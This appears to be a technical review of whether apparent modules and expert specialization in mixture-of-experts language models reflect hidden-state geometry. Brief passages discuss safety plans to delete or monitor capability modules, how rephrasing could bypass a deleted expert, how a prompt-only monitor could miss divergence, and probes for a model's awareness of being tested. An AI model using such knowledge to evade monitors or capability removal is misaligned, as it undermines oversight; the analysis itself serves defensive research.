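# When apparent modules in neural networks reflect representation geometry

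## What a module is, and what it means to call one an artifact

In the study of neural networks, a module is a part of a network that does an identifiable job and that an engineer can change or remove with little effect on the rest. Programmers design the modules in a computer program, but large language models get most of their internal organization from training on text, so researchers have to look for modules afterwards. They have found many candidates, such as groups of parameters that are active mainly on biology texts or mainly on computer code.

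Some AI safety plans depend on such candidate modules. If a model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen sat in one module, a developer could delete that module, switch it off for most users, or raise an alarm whenever it became active. But part of a network may be active on biology texts without being specialized for biology. The texts may resemble one another in some other respect, and the network may process similar texts in the same place.

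### Hidden states, directions and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector of several thousand numbers, called the token's hidden state. The surrounding text affects this vector. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of "bank", which should have different representations in "river bank" and "bank account".

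A vector of numbers is also a point in a space, and researchers mostly reason about hidden states spatially. Much of their work assumes that properties a person could name, such as a text being in Arabic, correspond to directions in that space. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, discuss this assumption under its usual name, the linear representation hypothesis. The common way to compare two hidden states *u* and *v* is cosine similarity:

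cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The numerator is the sum of the two vectors' entry-by-entry products. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Representation geometry refers to the distances, directions and clusters among hidden states.

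Most of the parameters in a language model belong to feed-forward blocks, one in each layer. Each block turns the hidden state into a longer list of intermediate numbers, applies a nonlinear function to them, and converts the result back to the original size. Each intermediate number is the activation of one neuron. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the output, scaled by its activation.

### The mixture-of-experts layer

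In a mixture of experts (MoE), many smaller feed-forward blocks, called experts, take the place of the single block, and each token passes through only a few of them. A component called the router picks which. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, set out the arrangement that modern open models share. The router holds one weight vector *w*ₑ and one constant *b*ₑ for each expert *e*, and computes a score from the token's hidden state *h*:

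score of expert *e* = *w*ₑ · *h* + *b*ₑ

The *k* experts with the highest scores process the token. A function called softmax exponentiates their scores and divides each by the total, which gives positive weights *g*ₑ that sum to one. The layer then adds up the selected experts' outputs in those proportions:

output = Σ *g*ₑ · Expertₑ(*h*), summed over the *k* selected experts

The other experts do nothing for that token, so a model can hold far more parameters than it uses at any moment. Among the four models that Yoon and colleagues studied, GPT-OSS-20B selects 4 of 32 experts in each layer and Qwen3-30B-A3B selects 8 of 128. Newer models select a much smaller share. *Kimi K3* (2026) presents a model that sends each token to 16 of 896 experts, using 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), an engineering paper on running the model, shows that its router is still a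 single linear map from 7,168 numbers to 896 scores. The model also adds a separate correction to each expert's score when selecting experts, and two further experts process every token.

Without intervention, training tends to concentrate tokens on a few experts and leave the rest undertrained. Developers therefore use load balancing, a training rule that keeps tokens spread across the experts. An expert's routing mass is the share of routing weight it receives over a set of tokens. Many claims about specialization start from this measure. For example, an expert with a large routing mass on biology texts and a small one elsewhere looks like a biology expert.

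The equations above contain no term for subject matter, so whether experts divide the work by subject is an empirical question. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) still called it controversial. Some studies report that certain experts are selected more often for particular domains, while others attribute the same routing to token identity, syntax or the geometry of hidden states.

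### Structure and function

Structural modularity is the degree to which a network's units form groups that are densely connected inside and weakly connected to each other. Researchers can measure it from the wiring diagram without running the network. Functional specialization is the degree to which a part contributes to one kind of task and not to others. Measuring it requires running the network, and usually disabling parts of it, to see what each part computes or what fails without it. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) treats modularity as very pronounced functional specialization.

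A network can be structurally modular without its modules specializing strongly in function. Béna and Goodman (2025) showed this in a simple case in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. They joined two small networks of 25 neurons each by a limited number of connections and showed each network its own handwritten digit. The correct answer depended on both digits, but roughly speaking, each half could recognize its own digit and pass the other half a single bit indicating whether the digit was odd or even. The wiring favored this division of labor, but the halves specialized only weakly, even at levels of structural modularity that researchers would ordinarily call high. They specialized strongly only when very few connections joined them. Their earlier paper, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), found the same with larger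 halves and somewhat different measures.

Béna and Goodman also varied how often the two digits matched. Specialization did not emerge when the digits were strongly correlated, since each digit already provided much information about the other. This result comes from a toy task, but natural text also contains many such correlations.

An MoE layer has structural modularity by construction, because neurons in different experts of the same layer have no connections to each other. The wiring therefore cannot show whether an expert is a module in the full sense, and neither can routing mass alone. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) measures separately which tokens an expert receives and which tokens its output makes more likely, and a true domain expert should score high on both. The fact that an expert received a token is also poor evidence that it was the right expert, because the router often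 picks badly. Yoon and colleagues replaced the router's choice in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B with 32 alternative sets of experts of the same size, and checked which set gave the highest probability to the next token of a correct mathematical solution. On the tokens where the alternatives averaged a probability of one half or less, the router's choice was best 0.8% of the time, while a random pick from the 33 sets would be best 3% of the time.

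### Three things "artifact" can mean

Calling an apparent module an artifact may mean that the same pattern would appear where there are no modules. Researchers can check this by comparing the result with a null model, which keeps chosen properties of the data but contains no modules. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper tests BERT, a language model, with random weights, so the network has learned nothing. Given 300 sentences from film reviews, a probe (a simple classifier trained on hidden states) could still tell positive from negative reviews with some success.

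The claim that a module is an artifact is supported when a null model scores about as well as the trained network. Beating chance isn't enough to rule this out, since some effects are large relative to chance but unremarkable compared with a randomized network. Randomizing every weight shows what the architecture and input contribute without training, while resetting a single block or using a half-trained checkpoint is a narrower test.

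A milder criticism is that the specialization is real but comes from how hidden states are arranged, as Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) argue in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. A router is a linear map, so tokens with similar hidden states get similar scores and tend to go to the same experts (the next section gives the proof). On this view, biology texts share experts because their hidden states were already close together before routing. Evidence for this would include overlap in expert use that rises and falls with the similarity of hidden states, and subject clusters that are visible in the hidden states before any routing. A stronger test would be to feed the same hidden states to a router with random weights. If that router separated the subjects about as well as the trained one, the router's training would explain little of the specialization.

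This charge is arguably less damaging than the word "myth" suggests. *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026), a survey, notes that the classical theory of these models defined specialization as a division of the input space into regions, with nearby inputs going to the same expert. An expert that receives one region throughout training may well learn to do something useful there. But the charge does undermine treating the expert as a unit with its own boundary. The expert receives tokens whose hidden states fall in a particular region, so if the hidden states move, it will receive different tokens.

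Finally, the grouping may be real but misnamed. A "biology expert", for example, may respond to some other property that biology texts share. To show this, an investigator has to vary the subject and that property separately and see which one the grouping follows. Sometimes no single name fits. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, found the 20 features that best predicted whether a token would go to a given expert, and sorted the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert with one coherent subject would have all 20 features in one cluster. In gpt-oss-20b, an expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters on average, compared with about 16.6 under random assignment. The experts therefore have some thematic coherence, but a one-word subject label misdescribes most of what sends tokens to them.

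These charges need different replies. If a null model reproduces the whole effect, there is nothing left to explain. But if an expert's specialization comes from representation geometry, the label "biology expert" may still be correct, or it may be wrong too.

### Geometry and meaning are not rivals

Routing that reflects geometry can also reflect meaning, because hidden states are arranged partly by meaning. In some cases, geometry is how the model encodes meaning. For example, Modell and colleagues extracted the part of GPT-2's hidden states that represents years of the twentieth century and found that the years lie along a curve in nearly chronological order (rank correlation above 0.99). In another model, the representations of color names form a rough loop in the order of the color wheel. Modell and colleagues also prove that if cosine similarity between nearby representations tracks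 how close the underlying values are, then distances along such a curve are proportional to distances between the values.

Routing can reflect similarity in meaning. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) compared the experts that a model used for images of 200 kinds of object, across all 19,900 pairs. The closer two kinds were in meaning, according to a standard dictionary of word relations, the more experts they shared, and the overlap was not limited to kinds that look alike. A router that groups inputs by their representation geometry will group them by meaning wherever meaning dominates that geometry. For any apparent module, we therefore need to find out which property of the input drives the grouping.

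### An example with two experts

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates. The first is the text's format, +3 for a question and −3 for ordinary prose. The second is its subject, +1 for biology and −1 for chemistry. A layer has two experts and sends each text to the expert with the higher score. The scoring weights are (1, 0.1) for expert 1 and (−1, −0.1) for expert 2.

| Text | Hidden state | Score of expert 1 | Score of expert 2 | Goes to |
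|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology question | (3, 1) | 3.1 | −3.1 | Expert 1 |
| Chemistry question | (3, −1) | 2.9 | −2.9 | Expert 1 |
| Biology prose | (−3, 1) | −2.9 | 2.9 | Expert 2 |
| Chemistry prose | (−3, −1) | −3.1 | 3.1 | Expert 2 |

Format determines the outcome in every case. A biology question has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a chemistry question but −0.8 with biology prose.

Now suppose a researcher collects 100 biology texts, of which 90 are questions, and 100 chemistry texts, of which 90 are prose. Expert 1 receives the questions, so it gets 90% of the biology and 10% of the chemistry and looks like a biology expert. A null model that shuffles the subject labels would not expose the mistake. It predicts that expert 1 gets about 50 of the biology texts, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the observed 90 is highly significant. The association with biology is real, but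 "biology expert" is the wrong name because the association comes from the format of the texts. If the researcher balances the formats, expert 1 receives half of the biology and half of the chemistry.

The outcome depends on the router's weights as well as the hidden states. If the hidden states stay the same but expert 1 has the weights (0.1, 1) and expert 2 has their negatives, expert 1 takes all of the biology in either format. The hidden states encode the subject in both versions, but only the second router gives it enough weight to determine which expert is chosen.

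Something close to this happens in real models. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes to tell whether a prompt comes from a test of the model or from an ordinary user, using benchmark questions for one class and casual chat for the other. When Devbunova rewrote ordinary users' prompts in benchmark format, the probe labeled 94.5% of them as tests. A probe trained on data that balanced format against purpose mislabeled only 7.2%. Information about purpose was in the hidden states, as the subject is in the example, but the first probe had relied on format.

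*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) makes a similar argument about types of reasoning, but on weaker evidence. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues trained a probe that separated deductive, inductive and abductive problems perfectly, and its accuracy fell to chance after they removed format information from the hidden states. But each type of problem had its own dataset, and the "format information" included which dataset each problem came from. Removing it also removed information about the type of reasoning, so accuracy would have fallen to chance whatever the model represents.

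Format also matters inside experts. Zhou and colleagues identified the neurons that contribute most on multiple-choice inputs and those that contribute most when the model writes free text, keeping the content category the same. The two sets shared 35% of their neurons on average, compared with 61% to 67% for two samples in the same format. A researcher who compares biology quizzes with chemistry essays would probably find a set of "biology neurons" that largely reflects the quiz format.

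### What a safety plan needs from a module

A plan to remove or monitor a dangerous capability through its module works only if the module contains the capability, little else depends on the module, and both conditions hold on new inputs and after further training.

Expert 1 in the example fails on every count. A developer who deletes it to remove the network's biology capability leaves the processing of biology prose intact and disrupts chemistry questions, and a user can accidentally bypass the deletion by rewriting a biology question as a statement. Real networks add complications that an example with two experts cannot show. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites cases in which researchers switch off a component and the behavior survives because other pathways compensate, so a component can take part in a capability without containing it. The mixed experts that Lasy and colleagues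 describe present the opposite problem, because removing one would probably damage several unrelated abilities along with the intended one.

Wang and colleagues found pairs of prompts for which the model used nearly the same experts while reading. For some pairs, expert use then diverged sharply as the model wrote its answers, and the routing of the prompts did not indicate which pairs would diverge. A monitor that checks only the prompt could miss this divergence.

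Further training looks somewhat more favorable. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by importance at successive stages of training in three families of open models. The rankings had median correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 between checkpoints of the initial training, and above 0.99 during the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning mostly preserves which neurons are important. Fine-tuning a model to bring back a deleted capability puts much more pressure on it.

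## Why a router follows the geometry of hidden states

Because a router is a linear map, two tokens with nearly the same hidden state get nearly the same scores. Wang and colleagues formalize this as a theorem and conclude that specialization is a property of the representation space, not of the routing architecture. The theorem is correct, but it supports only a weaker conclusion.

### A bound on the difference between two tokens' scores

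Stack the experts' weight vectors into a matrix *P* with one row per expert, so that the scores for a hidden state *h* are the entries of *Ph*. (Constants added to the scores cancel when we compare two tokens.) For tokens with hidden states *h*₁ and *h*₂, the scores differ by *P*(*h*₁ − *h*₂), which gives a simple bound:

‖*Ph*₁ − *Ph*₂‖ ≤ ‖*P*‖ · ‖*h*₁ − *h*₂‖

Here ‖*P*‖ is the largest factor by which *P* can stretch any vector. The bound may be loose, because *P* might stretch vectors most in a direction along which real hidden states hardly vary. Proposition 1 in Wang and colleagues' paper therefore takes the data into account. They collect the hidden states of many tokens and find the *r* directions that account for most of their total squared length. If Π is the operation that keeps only the part of a vector along these main directions, and *I* − Π keeps the rest, then:

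‖*Ph*₁ − *Ph*₂‖ ≤ ‖*P*Π‖ · ‖Π(*h*₁ − *h*₂)‖ + ‖*P*(*I* − Π)(*h*₁ − *h*₂)‖

The left side is the distance between the two tokens' lists of scores. On the right, ‖*P*Π‖ measures how strongly the router responds to the main directions, and ‖Π(*h*₁ − *h*₂)‖ measures how far apart the tokens are along them. The last term is a residual that measures how much everything outside the main directions affects the scores. The proof splits *h*₁ − *h*₂ into a part along the main directions and a part outside them, then uses the fact that the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths.

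When the residual is small, tokens that are close along the main directions must get close scores. Wang and colleagues checked whether the residual is small in DeepSeek V2 Lite with *r* = 1,200, and found that for most pairs of tokens, hardly any of the difference lay outside the main directions. But the actual differences in scores were far below the bound. Taking the data into account lowered the bound only modestly, because the router's weights already lay mostly along the main directions. Proposition 1 therefore gives an upper bound on the difference between two tokens' scores, but a poor estimate of its actual size.

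They then plotted the distance between hidden states against the distance between scores for all pairs of tokens from 16 web texts, at the middle layer of five models. The points form a rough triangle because pairs with close hidden states have close scores, while pairs with distant hidden states have scores anywhere from close to far apart.

Proposition 1 all but guarantees the first half of this result. It holds for any matrix *P*, including a random one or a linear classifier trained to separate biology from chemistry perfectly, so we cannot use it to determine whether a router has learned to separate subjects. The wide spread of scores among distant pairs is more informative because no theorem guarantees it.

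### Why raw similarity can mislead

Take a router with two experts, whose weight vectors are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and three possible hidden states:

| Hidden state | Cosine similarity with (10, 1) | Score of expert 1 | Score of expert 2 | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | Expert 1 |
| (10, −1) | 0.98 | −1 | 1 | Expert 2 |
| (−10, 1) | −0.98 | 1 | −1 | Expert 1 |

The first two states are almost identical by cosine similarity but go to different experts. The first and third states point in nearly opposite directions but get the same scores. Neither case violates Proposition 1. The first two states are a distance of 2 apart, *P* stretches that difference by √2, and the scores differ by 2.83, which is as much as the bound allows. Cosine similarity misleads here because the large first coordinate dominates it, and the router gives that coordinate no weight.

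The residual can also affect the scores. Across the first two states, the first coordinate accounts for 200 of the 202 units of squared length. If we set *r* = 1, Π keeps only that coordinate, ‖*P*Π‖ is zero, and the entire difference in scores comes from the residual.

Only distance along directions that can change the router's scores matters for routing. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) split each hidden state exactly into a part that lies in the span of the router's weight vectors and a part at right angles to all of them, which cannot affect routing at that layer. The second part has far more dimensions. In Kimi K3, for example, at least 6,272 of the hidden state's 7,168 dimensions have no effect on the scores.

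Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, remove one more direction by subtracting the average weight vector from each expert's own. This is possible because adding the same amount to every score changes neither the selection nor the softmax weights. With *E* experts, at most *E* − 1 directions then affect routing. In four models with 16 to 64 experts, reconstructing the router's choices from these directions recovered 98.9% to 99.9% of the selected experts. Using an equal number of the directions along which hidden states vary most recovered only 40.5% to 79.8%, so the *main* directions of hidden states are often poor predictors of routing.

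That comparison used at most 63 main directions, far fewer than the 1,200 in Wang and colleagues' check. Even in that check, discarding the other 848 directions of the hidden states changed the sixth-ranked expert for more than 40% of tokens, though the top-ranked expert mostly stayed the same. Some of these changes may only have reordered experts within the selected set.

### Is similarity "necessary and sufficient"?

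Tokens can share experts even when their hidden states are dissimilar. The third state in the table is one example, and the wide side of the triangle in Wang and colleagues' scatter plots contains many more. Similar hidden states are therefore not necessary for similar expert usage, although Wang and colleagues call hidden-state similarity "both necessary and sufficient to explain expert usage similarity" in their abstract. In the body of the paper, they acknowledge that dissimilar inputs can use similar experts, and give this as a reason why specialization may be even harder to understand than hidden states.

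The claim that close scores imply close hidden states becomes true if we measure similarity only along the directions that change relative scores. But it also becomes almost a tautology, because it then means that tokens get similar scores when the parts of their hidden states that determine the scores are similar.

The sufficiency claim is closer to correct, since tokens with similar hidden states get similar router scores, but they can still go to different experts. Suppose a router selects one expert, and gives one token scores of 0.51 and 0.49 and another token scores of 0.49 and 0.51. The tokens go to different experts even though their scores are close. Labzin and colleagues prove that when a router selects *k* experts, the selection stays the same if every score changes by less than half the gap between the *k*th and (*k*+1)th highest scores. *ReMoE* (2026) contains a similar result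 for routing probabilities. Both guarantees weaken as the gap narrows and disappear when it reaches zero.

An experiment in *L2R* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often a small change in a hidden state changes the selected experts. When slight random noise was added to the inputs of a standard linear router, the top expert stayed the same 97.4% of the time. The sets of eight selected experts had an average overlap of 0.968, measured as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. Swapping one expert out of eight gives an overlap of 7/9, or 0.78, so the average is what we would see if about one token in seven had a single expert swapped. Similar hidden states usually lead to the same experts, but a token that passes through dozens of layers will probably reach a few where a small change in its hidden state would change the selection.

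### What load balancing does to the shared direction

Hidden states at a given layer often share a large component, called the shared direction. If this component raised one expert's score more than the others', it would do so for nearly every token, and that expert would receive too many of them. Wang and colleagues formalize this in Proposition 2. They write each hidden state as *h* = μ + ξ, where μ is the shared component and ξ varies between tokens and averages to zero. Their simplified balancing loss is the squared distance between the experts' average routing probabilities and equal shares of 1/*E*.

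They also assume that all scores are close to zero. Softmax is then approximately linear, and an expert's probability is about

1/*E* + (its score − the average score) / *E*

Averaging the scores over tokens cancels the ξ terms and leaves only μ's contribution. The loss is close to its minimum only if μ adds about the same amount to every expert's score, in which case μ doesn't affect which experts the router selects.

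In the example above, μ is (10, 0) for the first two states, and the ξ's are (0, 1) and (0, −1). A router with weight vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) would send both states to expert 1, which load balancing penalizes. The weights (0, 1) and (0, −1) split the states evenly. The weights (5, 1) and (5, −1) also split them evenly, with scores of 51 and 49 for the first state and 49 and 51 for the second. The router can therefore weight the shared direction heavily, as long as it uses the same weight for every expert.

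The assumptions limit how much this result can explain. A router whose scores are all near zero gives every expert almost the same probability, and trained routers often don't do this. With larger scores, balance depends on how many tokens fall on each side of a boundary, and if the ξ's have a skewed distribution, an unequal contribution from μ could improve balance. Models also train mainly to predict text, with load balancing as a small additional term in the loss. Wang and colleagues therefore expect real routers to reduce the influence of the shared direction but not eliminate it.

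Wang and colleagues' evidence from trained models fits this expectation but is confounded. In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, the shared direction grows stronger with depth, and the router gives it less weight where it is strong. They found no such pattern in Trinity-Mini-Base, which balances its experts without an added loss. But the two models also used different optimizers (the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates), AdamW for gpt-oss-20b and Muon for Trinity. Trinity's hidden states also did not become more alike with depth, so its router had less of a shared direction to suppress. Their other main comparison, between DeepSeek V2 Lite and Moonlight, keeps the architecture the same but again changes both the optimizer and the balancing rule.

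### How the balancing batch can remove subject specialization

Proposition 2 may also explain an earlier finding in *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Training software usually computes the balancing loss on each small batch of text, which may hold only a few sequences, often on one subject. Qiu and colleagues instead computed it over the whole training batch of 512 or 1,024 sequences. With small batches, no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics, and the frequencies were similar across subjects. With the large batch, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics, and the frequencies differed clearly between subjects.

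The benefit came mainly from the diversity of the tokens in the calculation, not their number. Qiu and colleagues also computed the loss on small random samples drawn from the whole batch. One of their models reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better) of 8.041 with these samples, 8.038 with the whole batch and 8.167 with ordinary small batches. The random samples were as small as the ordinary batches, so the number of tokens can't explain the improvement between them.

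Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared direction changes from one small batch to the next, which keeps the router from settling on informative directions. Their equations support a more specific explanation. In a batch of only biology texts, μ includes whatever those texts have in common, and the same is true for chemistry. If the router has to give each of these vectors equal weight across experts, it must also give equal weight to the difference between them, which is what separates the two subjects. Lasy and colleagues argue similarly, without the algebra, that balancing over small batches spreads related tokens across experts, so each expert ends up with unrelated material.

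This finding complicates the claim that specialization belongs to the representation space and not to routing. Qiu and colleagues changed only how they computed the balancing loss, and subject specialization appeared or disappeared. The hidden states may have changed too, because they were learned at the same time as the routing. Even so, working out whether a model has subject-specialized experts would require knowing its balancing rule as well as its geometry.

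### How routers and experts learn from the same tokens

The theory so far treats the router as a fixed matrix. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) examines how training sets its weights. Training moves each weight vector along its gradient, the direction that changes the prediction error fastest. The score of expert *e* depends on *w*ₑ only through its product with the hidden state *x*, so the gradient for *w*ₑ is a multiple of *x*. Neurons inside the expert also begin by taking the product of a weight vector with *x*, so the gradients for those vectors are multiples of *x* too. If only the selected experts contribute to the output, only their weights receive these updates.

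Over training, an expert's router vector and its neurons' input weights thus become weighted sums of the same hidden states, those of the tokens routed to that expert. Ahrac and colleagues call this geometric coupling. It doesn't guarantee that the two sets of weights point the same way, because the multipliers in the sums can differ in size and sign. Suppose an expert receives tokens with hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the router's multipliers are 1 and 0.1 and a neuron's are 0.1 and 1, the resulting vectors have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2. AdamW weakens the connection further by rescaling each coordinate of an update, and Ahrac and colleagues concede in an appendix that it doesn't guarantee alignment.

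Whether alignment occurs is therefore an empirical question. Ahrac and colleagues gave 1,000 Wikipedia titles to OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Among selected experts, higher router scores were associated with larger outputs from both of the weight matrices that process an expert's input. The difference between selected and unselected experts was less consistent. In OLMoE, both matrices produced larger outputs in selected experts at every layer. In Qwen3, one matrix did so at all 48 layers but the other at only 13, and in DeepSeek the pattern was roughly reversed.

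### Whether load balancing makes router vectors alike

Ahrac and colleagues also trained two models with about a billion parameters each from the same starting weights. One used a standard balancing loss. The other balanced its experts by adjusting a constant for each one, raising it when the expert received too few tokens, so balancing sent no gradients to the router. The average cosine similarity between router vectors at three layers was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the loss, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 without it. Both models were trained with AdamW, so this is a cleaner comparison than the one between gpt-oss-20b and Trinity.

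They interpret the higher similarity as a collapse that leaves the router with less information for telling experts apart. But raw cosine similarity can mislead here, as it does for hidden states. The router vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.92, while (0, 1) and (0, −1) have a similarity of −1, yet both pairs route every token identically because only the differences between router vectors affect the selection. Subtracting the average vector first, as Labzin and colleagues do, would show whether those differences had shrunk.

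The training recipe clearly made the router vectors more alike, but the experiment also doesn't isolate load balancing as the reason. Ahrac and colleagues argue that the balancing loss sends every token's hidden state into every router vector, which gives all the vectors a common component. However, this loss depends on the scores only through softmax and the selection, and neither changes when all scores rise by the same amount. For each token, the loss's gradients on the scores therefore sum to zero, so under plain gradient descent this loss alone would leave the average router vector unchanged. The model with the balancing loss also had a z-loss, which penalizes the overall size of the scores and does push all the router vectors in a common direction. AdamW's rescaling could contribute as well.

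### Routers with no trained weights

If a router vector mostly summarizes the tokens its expert has received, an explicit summary should be able to replace it. Ahrac and colleagues tested this with a method based on k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Each expert keeps a running average of the hidden states sent to it, and each new token goes to the six experts whose averages have the highest cosine similarity with it, after a small correction for balance. This router isn't trained by gradient descent. *Mixture-of-Experts as Soft Clustering* (Liu, 2025) had described ordinary routing in similar terms, based mainly on experiments with small synthetic models.

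The table compares four routers, each trained for about 50 billion tokens in a model with 64 experts per layer. The last column shows how far the busiest expert's load exceeded the average.

| Router | Training perplexity | Perplexity on web text (C4) | Excess load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with balancing loss | 15.09 | 20.54 | 52.6% |
| Trained, with adjusted constants and a per-sequence loss | 15.03 | 20.44 | 10.2% |
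| Trained, with adjusted constants only | 15.01 | 20.40 | 8.4% |
| K-means | 15.40 | 21.01 | 3.7% |

The k-means router balanced its experts best, but its training perplexity was 2.6% higher than the best trained router's. The extra error was larger on rare tokens and on tokens near the boundary between experts, as expected of a method that represents each expert by its average token. A trained router evidently learns something beyond cluster averages, though apparently not much in a model of this size.

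There are two reasons for caution. First, the rest of the network trained alongside the k-means router and could arrange its hidden states to suit the router, so the experiment shows that a model can work well when it routes by clusters, but not that ordinary routers find clusters that were already there. Second, perplexity may not depend much on how a model groups its tokens.

Research on hash routing gives some support to the second worry. *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2021) replaced the router with a fixed table that assigned each vocabulary token to an expert, regardless of context. On Reddit conversations, a model without experts had a perplexity of 24.90. Adding a layer of 64 experts with a trained router lowered it to 23.65, but using a random table instead lowered it to 23.22. Grouping similar tokens with k-means did worse than the random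 table, at 23.90. Assigning experts by a token's position in the text gave no benefit.

These were small models by current standards, and trained routers did best in some of the other tests, including one with five expert layers and one with a much larger vocabulary. The clusters were also fixed groups of vocabulary items, whereas Ahrac and colleagues' clusters consist of hidden states, which depend on context and change during training. Still, a random table, which has no meaningful categories, performed about as well as a trained router or better in several settings. Ahrac and colleagues did not include a random table in their comparison, so it is hard to say how much of the k-means router's success comes from following geometry.

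### Inherited categories can still have meaning

A router cannot separate tokens that have the same hidden state, and it separates tokens with similar hidden states only when those states differ along directions that affect its scores. Routing can therefore use only distinctions already present in the hidden states, and the router's weights determine which ones it uses.

Those categories may still be meaningful. Ye and colleagues grouped tokens in gpt-oss-20b by the part of the hidden state that affects routing, by the part that doesn't, and by the whole. They then sampled some of the groups and drew ten tokens from each. For groups based on the routing part, the ten tokens included 4.3 different vocabulary items on average, compared with 1.1 for the other part and 1.4 for the whole hidden state. An automated rater found at least 95% of the groups interpretable under all three groupings.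 So the groups based on the whole hidden state were mostly repetitions of one word, while those based on the routing part contained different words with a similar function. In this model at least, the directions that affect routing seem to carry more abstract meaning than the hidden state as a whole.

The tokens sent to one expert can span several unrelated subjects. Lasy and colleagues wrote descriptions of experts that combined several unrelated features, and a language model used them to predict which tokens an expert would receive. These descriptions scored 0.49, against 0.30 for descriptions based on token statistics. Lasy and colleagues suggest that training might produce such mixtures because topics that seldom appear together can share an expert without much interference, while closely related topics would compete for the same neurons.

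Proposition 1 concerns which tokens an expert receives, so two experts with similar inputs could still compute different things. Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, found that the hidden states sent to different experts overlap heavily. In 18 layers from six models, the directions that best described each expert's inputs differed between experts about as much as they varied within a single expert's inputs. Yet in all 18 layers, the selected experts' directions fitted each token better than those of a comparable alternative set. Some of this advantage results from the method, because Tian and colleagues derived each expert's directions from the tokens that the router had sent to it. Their prediction tests give stronger evidence that experts with overlapping inputs were often not redundant. Adding the lower-ranked selected experts improved next-token prediction in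 24 of 39 comparisons, and the other 15 were inconclusive.

Ahrac and colleagues tested more directly whether experts use the information that determines routing. In one OLMoE layer at a time, they let the router choose experts as usual, then removed the component along each selected expert's router vector from that expert's input. For comparison, they removed components along 32 other directions taken from the expert's own weights. In 15 of the 16 layers, removing the router direction raised the model's loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing the median comparison direction did. In the remaining layer, the thirteenth, it lowered the loss slightly.

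Removing the router direction was usually among the five most damaging removals, but it did more damage than removing any of the 32 alternatives in just one layer. The comparison may also favor the router direction. The router selects tokens partly because they have a large component along that direction, so removing it probably takes more out of the input than removing an arbitrary one. The experiment makes it likely that experts use the information the router uses to select them, but it does not show what they compute with it.

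## What routing records show about subject specialization

Theory alone doesn't determine which distinctions a trained router uses. Researchers can find out directly by running texts through a model and recording which experts process each token. In 2024, developers of open MoE models published several such records, which seemed to contradict one another.

### The early disagreement

*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) reports almost no subject specialists in Mixtral, a model that selects two of eight experts in each layer. In the first, middle and last layers, scientific papers, biomedical abstracts and philosophy papers used the experts in very similar proportions. Only a set of computer-generated mathematics problems differed slightly. There was more of a pattern in the routing of individual tokens. For example, indentation in code always went to the same experts.

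A month later, *OpenMoE* (2024) reported much the same for a model with 32 experts, with one apparent exception. Expert 21 received many tokens from both code and mathematics, but the tokens it received most often included the equals sign, the word "and" and the line break, which are common in both. Other experts also received groups of similar tokens. For example, "have", "has" and "had" often went to expert 30. A token such as "ed" went to the same few experts whatever word it ended. The paper concludes that the model routes by token identity and not by meaning. That may be a little too strong, since Japanese and Korean text often went to the same expert despite sharing few tokens.

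*OLMoE* (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a model that selects 8 of 64 experts in each layer. With even routing, each expert would receive 12.5% of the tokens from any source. One expert in the first layer received nearly all the tokens from scientific papers, and many others received well over or under 12.5% of the tokens from particular sources. General web text was routed much more evenly. The same analysis of Mixtral again showed almost no preferences. Wang and colleagues list the technical report on DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, among the studies that found different experts active on different kinds of text.

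Differences between the models probably explain part of the disagreement. Mixtral's developers seem to have made its experts by copying one existing feed-forward block, so all eight would have started out identical. Both *OLMoE* and *OpenMoE* suggest that this left the experts too similar to specialize. Qiu and colleagues' experiments showed that the balancing rule matters too.

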